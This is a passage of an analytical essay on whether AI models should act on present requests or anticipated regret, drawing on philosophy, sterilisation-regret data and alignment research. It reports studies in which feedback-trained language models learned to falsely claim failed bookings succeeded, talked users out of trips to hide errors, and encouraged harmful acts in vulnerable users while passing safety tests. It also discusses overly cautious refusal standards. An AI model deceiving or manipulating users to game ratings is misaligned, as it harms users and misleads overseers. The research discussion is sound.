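All of these rules treat people's attitudes more or less as given, but people can become content with a bad situation because they have stopped hoping for a better one. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such attitudes adaptive preferences and compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People adjust in this way without noticing, unlike when they deliberately try to want only what they can have.

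Martha Nussbaum gives a starker example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a desert area of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about either before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they complained much more. A system that measured success by low dissatisfaction would have counted the programme as a failure.

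An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a teenager's teachers have told her that university is not for people like her, and she asks the assistant to withdraw her application. It predicts, correctly, that she will be content at 30 and never think about the decision again. But her contentment may only reflect how little her teachers taught her to expect. The assistant should at least tell her about grants and entry requirements before withdrawing the application.

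Nussbaum judges people's lives partly by a list of things they should be able to have and do, such as being healthy and getting an education. This avoids relying on contentment, but it invites outsiders to dismiss what people say about their own lives. Elizabeth Barnes, for example, has criticised the claim that deaf people who are glad to be deaf have merely adapted to a worse option. Harman's argument offers a way to avoid such dismissal. She does not think deaf people's gladness is misguided, but she does not infer from it that deafness is as good as hearing. An assistant can likewise accept a person's contentment as reasonable without treating it as proof that an earlier choice was right.

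### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families already face conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes. The best-known dispute concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she then caught a dangerous but treatable infection.

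Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a piece of music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a success. Margo still has pleasures, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. Her earlier self could, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made then.

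Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that this gives the earlier self too much power. People who sign directives often know little about what dementia will be like, and Margo cannot reconsider hers in light of her experience. Many people also do not think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. Margo is now content and would benefit from antibiotics, and Dresser thought this should count for more than her directive.

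Paul argues in *Whose Preferences?*, a commentary on a similar case, that there may be no fact about what such a patient "really" wants. Mrs Black, the patient in that case, once preferred to refuse treatment if she could no longer recognise her family. She now cannot recognise them, but she is happy and prefers to be treated. Paul sees no higher preference that could settle the conflict, and concludes that relatives should not treat her earlier directive as a guide to what she wants now.

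For the photographs, both sides of the dispute seem to favour doing what the owner asks. Dworkin would defer to a person who can still judge their own life, as the owner can. Dresser would attend to the person who exists now rather than the future one who will miss the photographs. The owner will still be competent in three years, so Dworkin's reason for letting an earlier decision bind a later self would not apply. If anything can still be recovered by then, the owner may ask for it back.

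### Sterilisation and the fear of regret

Some doctors refuse to sterilise young patients because they fear the patients will regret it. Researchers have measured regret after sterilisation. An assistant that refused requests based on group averages would be acting much like these doctors.

*Poststerilization regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) followed 11,232 American women who had tubal sterilisations between 1978 and 1987. An estimated 20.3% of those aged 30 or younger at the operation expressed regret in an interview within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those who were older. *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, using a national survey from 2015 to 2019, found a smaller gap, with regret among 12.6% of women sterilised at ages 21 to 30 and 6.7% of those sterilised when older. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, also found that women sterilised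 younger were more likely to regret it.

If 20.3% of women would regret the operation, refusing it to everyone would prevent those regrets but also turn away the 79.7% who would have expressed none. That is 3.9 such women for each regret prevented. The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

| Women sterilised | Expressed regret | Women without regret refused, per regret prevented |
|---|---|---|
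| At 30 or younger, all (Hillis) | 20.3% | 3.9 |
| At 30 or younger, within a year of a birth (Hillis) | 22.3% | 3.5 |
| At 30 or younger, 8 or more years after a birth (Hillis) | 8.3% | 11.0 |
| At 30 or younger, no children (Hillis) | 6.3% | 14.9 |
| Over 30 (Hillis) | 5.9% | 15.9 |
| At 21 to 30 (2015–2019 survey) | 12.6% | 6.9 |
| Over 30 (2015–2019 survey) | 6.7% | 13.9 |

A doctor who refuses everyone aged 30 or younger therefore has to believe that a regret is, on average, about four times as bad as refusing someone an operation they would never have regretted. For young women without children, it would have to be about 15 times as bad. These women regretted the operation about as often as women over 30, although a doctor might expect them to be the most likely to change their minds. Their true rate of regret could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1% to 9.4%, so the figure of 15 could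 be as low as about 10 or as high as about 31.

The calculation favours refusal in one respect, because it includes the regret that refusal prevents but not any harm that refusal causes. Some of the women who would have regretted the operation might also regret an unwanted pregnancy. But Hillis and colleagues could follow only women whom a doctor had agreed to sterilise. A childless woman of 25 who persuaded a doctor in 1980 may have been unusually sure of her decision, so the women whom doctors turned away might have regretted the operation more often.

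Harman's argument also makes it harder to judge the policy by its results. After a doctor refuses a woman's request, she may have a child, love the child, and thank the doctor. Her gratitude is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the doctor was right, any more than the young mother's gladness shows that she was right to conceive at fourteen. A doctor who remembers such thanks and never hears from the other patients will judge refusal too favourably.

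A patient's judgement can also keep changing after the decision. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), an early report from the project that Hillis and colleagues later analysed, found that 2.0% of 5,022 women regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. From those figures alone, regret would have seemed very rare. In the more recent survey, age at the interview was the only factor significantly associated with regret after the researchers adjusted for the others, and older women reported less regret. Some women may therefore regret the operation at 35 but no longer regret it at 50. Anyone who wants to defer to a patient's later judgement has to say which one, and why it should outrank the others.

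Hillis and colleagues' results support advice more specific than a warning about age. Among women aged 30 or younger, regret was 22.3% for those sterilised within a year of a birth and 11.3% for those sterilised four to seven years after one. A doctor can tell a patient who has just had a baby about this difference and offer to delay the operation, while leaving the decision to her.

### Standards for the role

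In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should aim to meet the standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than to satisfy preferences. Everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. They would therefore reject the choice between following a present wish and anticipating later regret. People already judge professionals this way. A good archivist who is told to destroy private papers checks that the person owns them and understands that the loss is permanent, but isn't expected to work out whether the owner will be happier without them.

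On this view, an assistant that manages files would delete the photographs after a clear warning, because people can reasonably expect that of it. A system that a clinic uses to support people after a breakup might have to suggest waiting, even though the owner's wish and the predicted regret would be the same. Users could also learn the standards in advance and complain when a system breaks them.

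Somebody still has to write the standards. Doctors who refuse to sterilise young women may sincerely believe that their role requires them to refuse, and anyone trying to show them that this standard is poor would need the regret rates as part of the case. People who disagree about how much a later judgement should count will disagree about it again when they negotiate what an assistant is for. A general-purpose assistant makes this harder because its role is broad enough to include both an archivist's work and something like a counsellor's. They can still negotiate a rule that they find acceptable despite disagreeing about the philosophy, such as a month's delay, which the owner can waive, before any permanent deletion.

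## Whether avoiding regret rewards changing the person

An assistant that talks to someone every day can influence what they later think, but the arguments about later judgement mostly assume people reach it on their own. If developers score the assistant on how much regret people report, it can improve its score by serving people better, hiding what went wrong, or changing what they care about.

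Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to delete photographs of a former partner, and 20 of them would later miss the pictures and wish it had refused. The table gives invented results for four ways of handling the requests.

| What the assistant does | People who report regret | People who lose photographs they would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the photographs at once | 20 | 20 |
| Archives them for a month, then deletes them | 12 | 12 |
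| Deletes them at once and falsely says there is a backup | 9 | 20 |
| Deletes them at once, then spends months telling people that keepsakes are for those who can't move on | 5 | 20 |

The last policy gets the best score, although it saves nobody's photographs. The false backup stops the regret signal without preventing the loss, like the beam that keeps someone from pressing the Outcome Pump's regret button. Nobody has to plan either policy, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and a score based on reported regret does not depend on how the regret was avoided.

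### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of a machine that learns from rewards has one fixed rule for scoring the machine's actions. Their model adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own scoring rule, and the AI's actions can change both the state and the outside world. The designer therefore has to decide which state's rule to use when scoring the AI's actions.

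In the simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original views. The table shows the totals over three steps, counting doing nothing as 0.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing | What the AI does |
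|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Converts him |

A recommender system that counts clicks as they happen uses something like Bob's preferences at each moment. Converting him raises the total score from the third step, once the later scores outweigh his first objection. If the system instead scores every step by his final preferences, converting him raises the total after a single step, because his original objection never counts.

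Scoring by final preferences is the closest of the three to judging a system by later regret. Carroll and colleagues compare it to RLHF, because an answer may flatter or mislead people before they rate it.

Avoiding regret is slightly different from maximising satisfaction, though. Bob will be glad whether the AI leaves him alone or converts him, so a system that only minimised regret would have no reason to prefer either. This gives Bob little protection, because if there is even a small chance that he will complain of a dull evening when left alone, converting him produces less expected regret.

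The numbers alone are not enough to conclude that converting Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a person who hates running might come to love it after an assistant persuades them to try it. Many people would welcome that, even though the person objected at first and approved only after the assistant had changed them.

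### Why earlier preferences are not a safe standard

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts out with views worth protecting. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him the material and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They describe a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences, which might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have questioned.

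This standard can also reward changing the person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he won't pursue poetry unless encouraged. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every step at −10. A system that scores his life by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Satisfying his original preferences changes them, even though that isn't the system's goal.

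Planning less far ahead helps in some cases. An AI that considered only the next step, and scored it by Bob's preferences at that moment, would leave him alone, because showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100. But the same AI would favour clickbait, which gets a click now but later makes people trust its recommendations less. An AI that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer-term planning.

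A longer planning horizon also gives the gains from influencing someone more time to outweigh any initial loss. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will change them, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, if changing someone loses 500 points at once and then gains 2 points a day, the gains make up for the loss after 250 days.

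This complicates the case for hindsight feedback, because waiting longer for someone's judgement can reveal more regret but also gives the assistant longer to influence that judgement. The simulated hindsight in the shopping experiment partly avoids this problem, because the predicted outcome does not depend on what the assistant said. But it does not help if the assistant has changed what the shopper wants from a television.

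### A standard that every version of the person accepts

Carroll and colleagues also proposed a more cautious standard. It allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it cannot improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. The system may still influence the person within these limits.

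Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob. This is true even if he is already a conspiracy theorist and wants more, because his original self objects.

The request about the photographs is an ordinary case to which this standard can be applied. If the assistant does nothing, the pictures stay where they are. In the earlier example, the present owner scores this −11 and the owner in three years scores it +8. Both score deletion 0, which leaves the later owner worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, so deletion fails the standard. The present owner scores hiding the pictures in an archive −6, and the later owner scores it +8. The archive passes because neither is worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

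The archive is a sensible compromise, but without one the assistant would have to refuse. Doing nothing is a natural baseline for a system that recommends videos, but when someone has asked an assistant to act, doing nothing overrides their request. A standard meant to be cautious therefore lets the objections of any possible future self block what the person wants now.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assumed that the system knows exactly what the person prefers and how those preferences will change, so the difficulty they found does not come from a lack of data. A real system would have to estimate both the preferences and how they will change.

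### An assistant that learned to talk people out of a trip

The model shows when influencing the person would be rewarded, but a machine still has to discover this during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would make this discovery. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

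In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. After training, the assistant sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes carried on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more details. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip: "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the question persuades the user not to travel, they have no reason to mind that the booking failed.

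Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by, for example, drugs, violence or theft. Some of them rewarded encouragement, and the researchers gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

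Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, and the researchers defend the users' feedback as realistic only for a minority of people. The users also gave their ratings during or straight after the conversation, so the experiment does not directly test training on later regret. Collecting ratings later would probably solve part of the problem, because a traveller would discover the false booking at the airport and give a terrible rating. But a traveller who had been talked out of going might never learn that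 the tool had failed, and might be grateful for its advice about the weather.

### How the study of real conversations defined harm

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm of this kind in real use of Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. Regret is not part of the definition, so a contented person can still be disempowered.

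The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as routine technical work, and left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred. The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

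| | Severe potential for harm | Harm visibly occurred | What counted as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | The user was convinced of something false, or acted on it. Regret was not required. |
| Values | About 1 in 2,100 | None found | The user took on a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it. |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | The user acted because of the AI, then expressed regret or resentment, or said the action did not reflect their own judgement. |

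In this sample, the rates correspond to roughly 720 conversations with harm to beliefs and 270 with harm to actions. These are small fractions, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

### Harm without regret

People in the study often regretted sending AI-written messages but mostly did not regret taking up false beliefs. The coding rules produced part of this contrast, because they counted an action as harmful only if the person objected to it afterwards. Someone who sent an AI-written message that ended a friendship, and remained pleased with it, would not appear in the 0.018%. The study therefore cannot show how often people regret such messages, or that they recognise their bad actions but not their false beliefs.

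The result for beliefs is more informative because the researchers could count a case even if the person saw nothing wrong. Some people in this group lost money, got into legal trouble or became isolated. A developer who looked only for expressed regret would have missed most of them. An assistant trained to reduce regret would have had little reason to correct their beliefs, since learning the truth might have caused the regret it was meant to avoid.

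The rule for values leaves an even larger gap. It counts a person whose values the assistant changed only if they later reject the change, so it misses anyone persuaded so thoroughly that they never object. A score based on regret could reward that outcome, and because the rule excludes such cases, finding none is almost no evidence that they don't happen. The rule has a sensible purpose, since people also change their values through honest discussion, and a transcript may not show the difference.

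Approval ratings can miss a similar problem. In Sharma and colleagues' separate set of 563,612 rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, about 80% received a thumbs-up. Risky conversations got above-average approval in all three categories. Approval was below average when people had visibly regretted an action or disowned a value, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief.

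Training on raw ratings might therefore encourage an assistant to confirm false beliefs. Developers commonly instead use a preference model, which learns from human judgements to score an assistant's answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

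### What the study cannot establish

Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably lower bounds, because they saw each conversation on its own and missed any regret that came later. All the conversations came from one company's consumer service, and other assistants may attract different users and behave differently.

The automated ratings are another source of error. In a check on 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of potential harm and amplifying factors such as vulnerability matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The checks on actual harm were much weaker. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the results agreed with their own judgement on a handful of examples, and they found no examples for values. The classifier also had to judge whether a belief was false from the transcript alone, which is easier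 for a claim about aliens than for one about what someone's partner secretly feels.

The study does not show how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs without Claude. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received and accepted them with little resistance, so Claude mostly went along with users rather than steering them. The study also did not test whether Claude had learned to avoid regret.

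### Judging by preferences the system did not change

One remedy, which Carroll and colleagues include among their eight standards, is to score the system by the preferences a person would have had without it. Under this standard, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts with his original views. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his original views once the AI stopped showing him conspiracy theories, so it shows him at most one more. This avoids the lock-in that comes from using his initial preferences.

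But it does not help Derek, who would keep wanting to be a poet if the AI left him alone, so the AI still pushes him into a life he hates. It also limits what a system can do for people who would benefit from change. A good tutor may get a student to care about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. Without the assistant, a teenager who has learned to expect little from her education might have stayed content with that.

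The standard also depends on what the same person would have wanted without the system, which nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure how people interact are never neutral. Even asking about a preference can alter it. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than how many die, even though the odds are the same. A realistic baseline may have to be a plainer assistant instead of no influence at all.

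Kanwal and Tran would regulate preference change rather than try to prevent it. They think changes should be coherent, grounded in truth and protected from manipulation, and that people should endorse them on reflection. They point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that health services try to weaken the desire to smoke. But requiring endorsement has the same problem as regret, because an assistant that can change someone's values may also change what they endorse on reflection.

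Asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they accept might help. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use the term "preference-change preferences" for preferences about how one's preferences are formed. Someone might be happy for an assistant to argue with them about their diet but object to it raising the subject every time they feel lonely. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent such wishes, because it scores actions and outcomes but not the change from one set of preferences to another.

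A randomised experiment could show whether an assistant lowers regret by changing people's judgement. Suppose 2,000 people ask researchers to delete photographs, and the researchers carry out every request in the same way. Half then use an assistant trained to reduce reported regret, and the other half use one that performs the same tasks but never raises the subject. After a year, 8% of the first group regret the deletion, compared with 20% of the second. Better handling of the requests can't explain the 12-point gap, because every request was handled the same way.

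Some of the gap might come from honest comfort, which people may welcome. To find out, researchers could show participants what the assistant had told them, check it for falsehoods, and ask whether they accepted that kind of influence. They could then train another assistant using only the comparison group's judgements. If this remedy works, people who use the new assistant should regret an identical deletion about as often as the comparison group does. Their regret should fall only when the assistant improves the result, for example by offering an archive first.

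### Using forecasts only to trigger warnings

Developers could also leave regret out of the assistant's score. A separate model would forecast regret and be scored only on accuracy. If the forecast regret were high, the assistant would mention the reason once and let the person decide. Because later regret would not lower its score, the assistant would have no incentive to hide the result or talk the person into liking it. Developers could train the forecasting model on judgements that people have already given, which it cannot influence.

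Warnings can still be manipulative. The assistant learned to make its considerate-sounding remark about the weather in New York because the remark avoided a bad rating. If developers rewarded warnings according to how satisfied people were afterwards, they would bring back the original problem. Predicting regret can also help cause it, because people who are told they will regret a decision may be quicker to find fault with it.

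Forecasts of regret would also fail to protect many people with false beliefs. If someone is going to confront a relative over an imaginary plot and never regret it, an accurate forecast of regret will be low and the assistant won't give a warning. It would need a separate reason to speak up, such as a rule to tell people when the evidence doesn't support a serious accusation they are about to act on.

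To test the warnings, researchers could forecast regret for many reversible requests and then randomly choose which people to warn, including some whose forecast regret is low. If the assistant is informing people, its warnings should change more minds when forecast regret is high, and people who drop their requests should still be glad months later. If the warnings change as many minds when forecast regret is low, the assistant is probably just good at discouraging people. Independent reviewers would also need to check that each warning was true, because a person who gave up a trip over a storm that never existed might report no regret.

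## When AI systems ask before acting, and what asking costs

Warnings and questions can help only if AI systems use them at the right moments. Developers use training to try to influence when models warn or ask, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

### What developers tell their systems

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is largely about whose instructions come first. The company's own rules outrank instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. Within these limits, a model should honour what the user asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow this ranking "even when some people might disagree with the result", because it values people's autonomy.

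OpenAI does not want literal compliance, though. One risk it lists is an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". The model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Under one of the more detailed rules, a model may set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake, which might cover Fred's request for the empty box. Under another, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so a midnight order to send a message would override the user's own earlier instruction to hold it until morning.

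These rules come from the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, and the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes mainly to the guidance on teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

Anthropic gives more prominence to people's longer-term interests. *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It also says Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims conflict when a competent adult insists on something that Claude expects them to regret.

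The constitution generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, but Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules make most sense where errors are so serious that people need to predict what the system will do. By that reasoning, a fixed rule about asking for confirmation is easier to justify for permanent deletion than for a restaurant booking.

| Company | Published rule | Position it follows |
|---|---|---|
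| OpenAI | Honour users' requests unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with them | Do what the person asked |
| OpenAI | Ask when an action depends on a guess about what the user wants | Treat the request as evidence and ask |
| OpenAI | Set aside an instruction that looks like a mistake | Act on what the person would endorse, but only to correct errors |
| OpenAI | Take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse | Compatible with all three |
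| Anthropic | Care about people's deeper interests and intentions | Act on what the person would endorse |
| Anthropic | Treat people as able to determine what is good for them | Do what the person asked |
| Anthropic | Don't undermine legitimate human attempts to stop the system, even when confident | Do what the person asked, when the order is to stop |

Both companies therefore mix the three positions. They also both acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

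### What prompts an agent to ask

In the photograph example, the case for asking depended heavily on how bad the regret would be. Agents seem to respond much less to that than to whether an instruction leaves something unspecified.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents and the known behaviour of software tools, then wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread to other people and could not be undone. Each task's files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The agents could run commands without approval.

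Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the potential for damage made little difference. Overall, the agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The agent that asked most often, Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5, asked in 42.0% of runs on contained systems and 47.1% on shared ones.

Ji and colleagues explain that when a request doesn't specify a target, the agent has an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete. Greater danger is a reason for caution, but it doesn't create a missing detail for the user to supply. Neither does the prospect that someone will regret a clear request. The owner of the photographs has said exactly which folder to delete, so an agent that asks only about missing details would go ahead without asking.

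When the agents didn't ask, they often guessed badly. They changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. When the target was fully identified, 67.9% of actions did the right thing and nothing more, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets.

The finding about danger is less certain than the finding about targets. The instructions had only two levels of potential damage but four levels of vagueness, and the danger appeared only in their wording. An agent connected to a company's live systems might see more signs that it should be careful.

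The software a model runs in also affects how often it asks. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the company's Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open alternative. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated way to do it. If so, developers could get an agent to ask more often without retraining its model.

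### What a question can repair

A person can leave out the goal of a task, the background needed to carry it out, or a restriction on how to do it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these omissions in 48 tasks, using every combination of five models and four agent programs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the job and respected the restrictions in the full version of the task, including any left out of the instructions.

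Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the same task with full instructions.

| What the instructions left out | Finished the job | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
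| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A restriction | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answering the agents' questions would have rescued many tasks with no stated goal but very few with a missing restriction, because the agents rarely asked when a restriction was missing. No run with a missing restriction succeeded, so the estimated 3.2% success rate with answers comes entirely from runs in which the agent asked. About three quarters of runs succeed with full instructions, so the agents must have asked in only about 4% of the runs with a missing restriction. If they had asked every time, the same method would have given an estimate of 76.5%.

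It is hard to blame the agents for all of this. In one scheduling task, the full instructions banned access to secret material, and the shorter version omitted the ban. But people often discover their restrictions this way, when someone does something they had not thought to forbid. The agent finishes the job and sees no sign that anything is wrong, but the person is unhappy with how it did the work.

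The estimate is also generous in assuming that any question, however poor, gets a complete answer that the agent then uses properly.

### How much each question adds

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that agents could normally make good progress on. They then compared the results with and without a tool that let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing.

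On 100 tasks that involved finding and using the right software tools, asking raised the success rate of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5, and asked more questions each time, so each of its questions added only 0.07 points to the success rate, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5. But on a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing, though it had started 10 points ahead of GPT-5.2.

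Pu and colleagues also changed what Sonnet 4.5 knew about its user. Without asking, the model completed an average of 39.3% of the steps the researchers checked in each task.

| What the instructions told the agent about its user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
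| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting there waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The gain per question shrank as the number of questions grew. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per question. Whether those last 80 questions were worthwhile depends on how much each one bothers the user. Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks of asking (interruption, waiting for a reply, and loss of trust in an agent that asks too much) but did not measure any of them.

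Some questions reveal something about the user but can't improve the choice. For example, asking which airline a traveller prefers doesn't help when both available flights are with the same airline. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to avoid such questions.

One training method runs a task twice from the same point, once with a particular question and once without, and rewards the agent according to the difference between the two runs. On a simulated travel test, a small model trained this way scored 13.2 percentage points higher than the best competing method. The same approach could train agents to give useful warnings, but only if the reward included what people thought of the result later.

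### When to ask

An answer loses value as the agent does more work without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 40% of those actions depend on it, the answer can be worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

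To measure the loss, the researchers supplied the missing information in 84 tasks at different points, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They tested four models, but tested one of them on only some of the tasks. The clearest results come from short tasks, which required 6 to 20 actions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the information | Goal was missing | Data source or tool was missing |
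|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that is unsure of the goal should therefore ask almost immediately. It can wait somewhat longer to ask where the data is, perhaps because it can find some of the data by searching.

Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer, but their figures barely support this. The largest drop in the table, from 33% to 25%, amounts to about two of the 28 combinations of task and model. On coding tasks, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none. When the goal was missing, for example, 71% succeeded with the late answer and 46% without it.

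On their own, the models asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

This timing applies to clarifying questions, but a request for permission may work better later, because someone can judge a finished email more easily than a plan to write one. An agent might ask at the start who the email is for and what it should achieve, then show the draft just before sending it. The last chance to prevent regret comes just before an irreversible step, however much work the agent has already done.

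### Permission to send

The students who had the agent OpenClaw email a professor wanted this kind of pause, although their instruction was clear. Pochampally and colleagues also measured the students' trust in the agent on each task. It averaged 3.10 out of 5 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. The email was the only task for which the students' wish to approve the action, at 4.65, exceeded their trust.

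Poor work by the agent does not seem to fully explain the difference, since most students found the email at least adequate. One said that sending it unchecked might be risky, but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". The students trusted the agent most when it compared three internship offers, a task that also called for judgement but in which it only made a recommendation.

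Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted to an action that was both irreversible and visible to someone else. The study can't separate the effects of these features, because the email had both. Another study could do so by comparing the permanent deletion of a private file with a reversible change to a shared calendar entry, both made by the agent.

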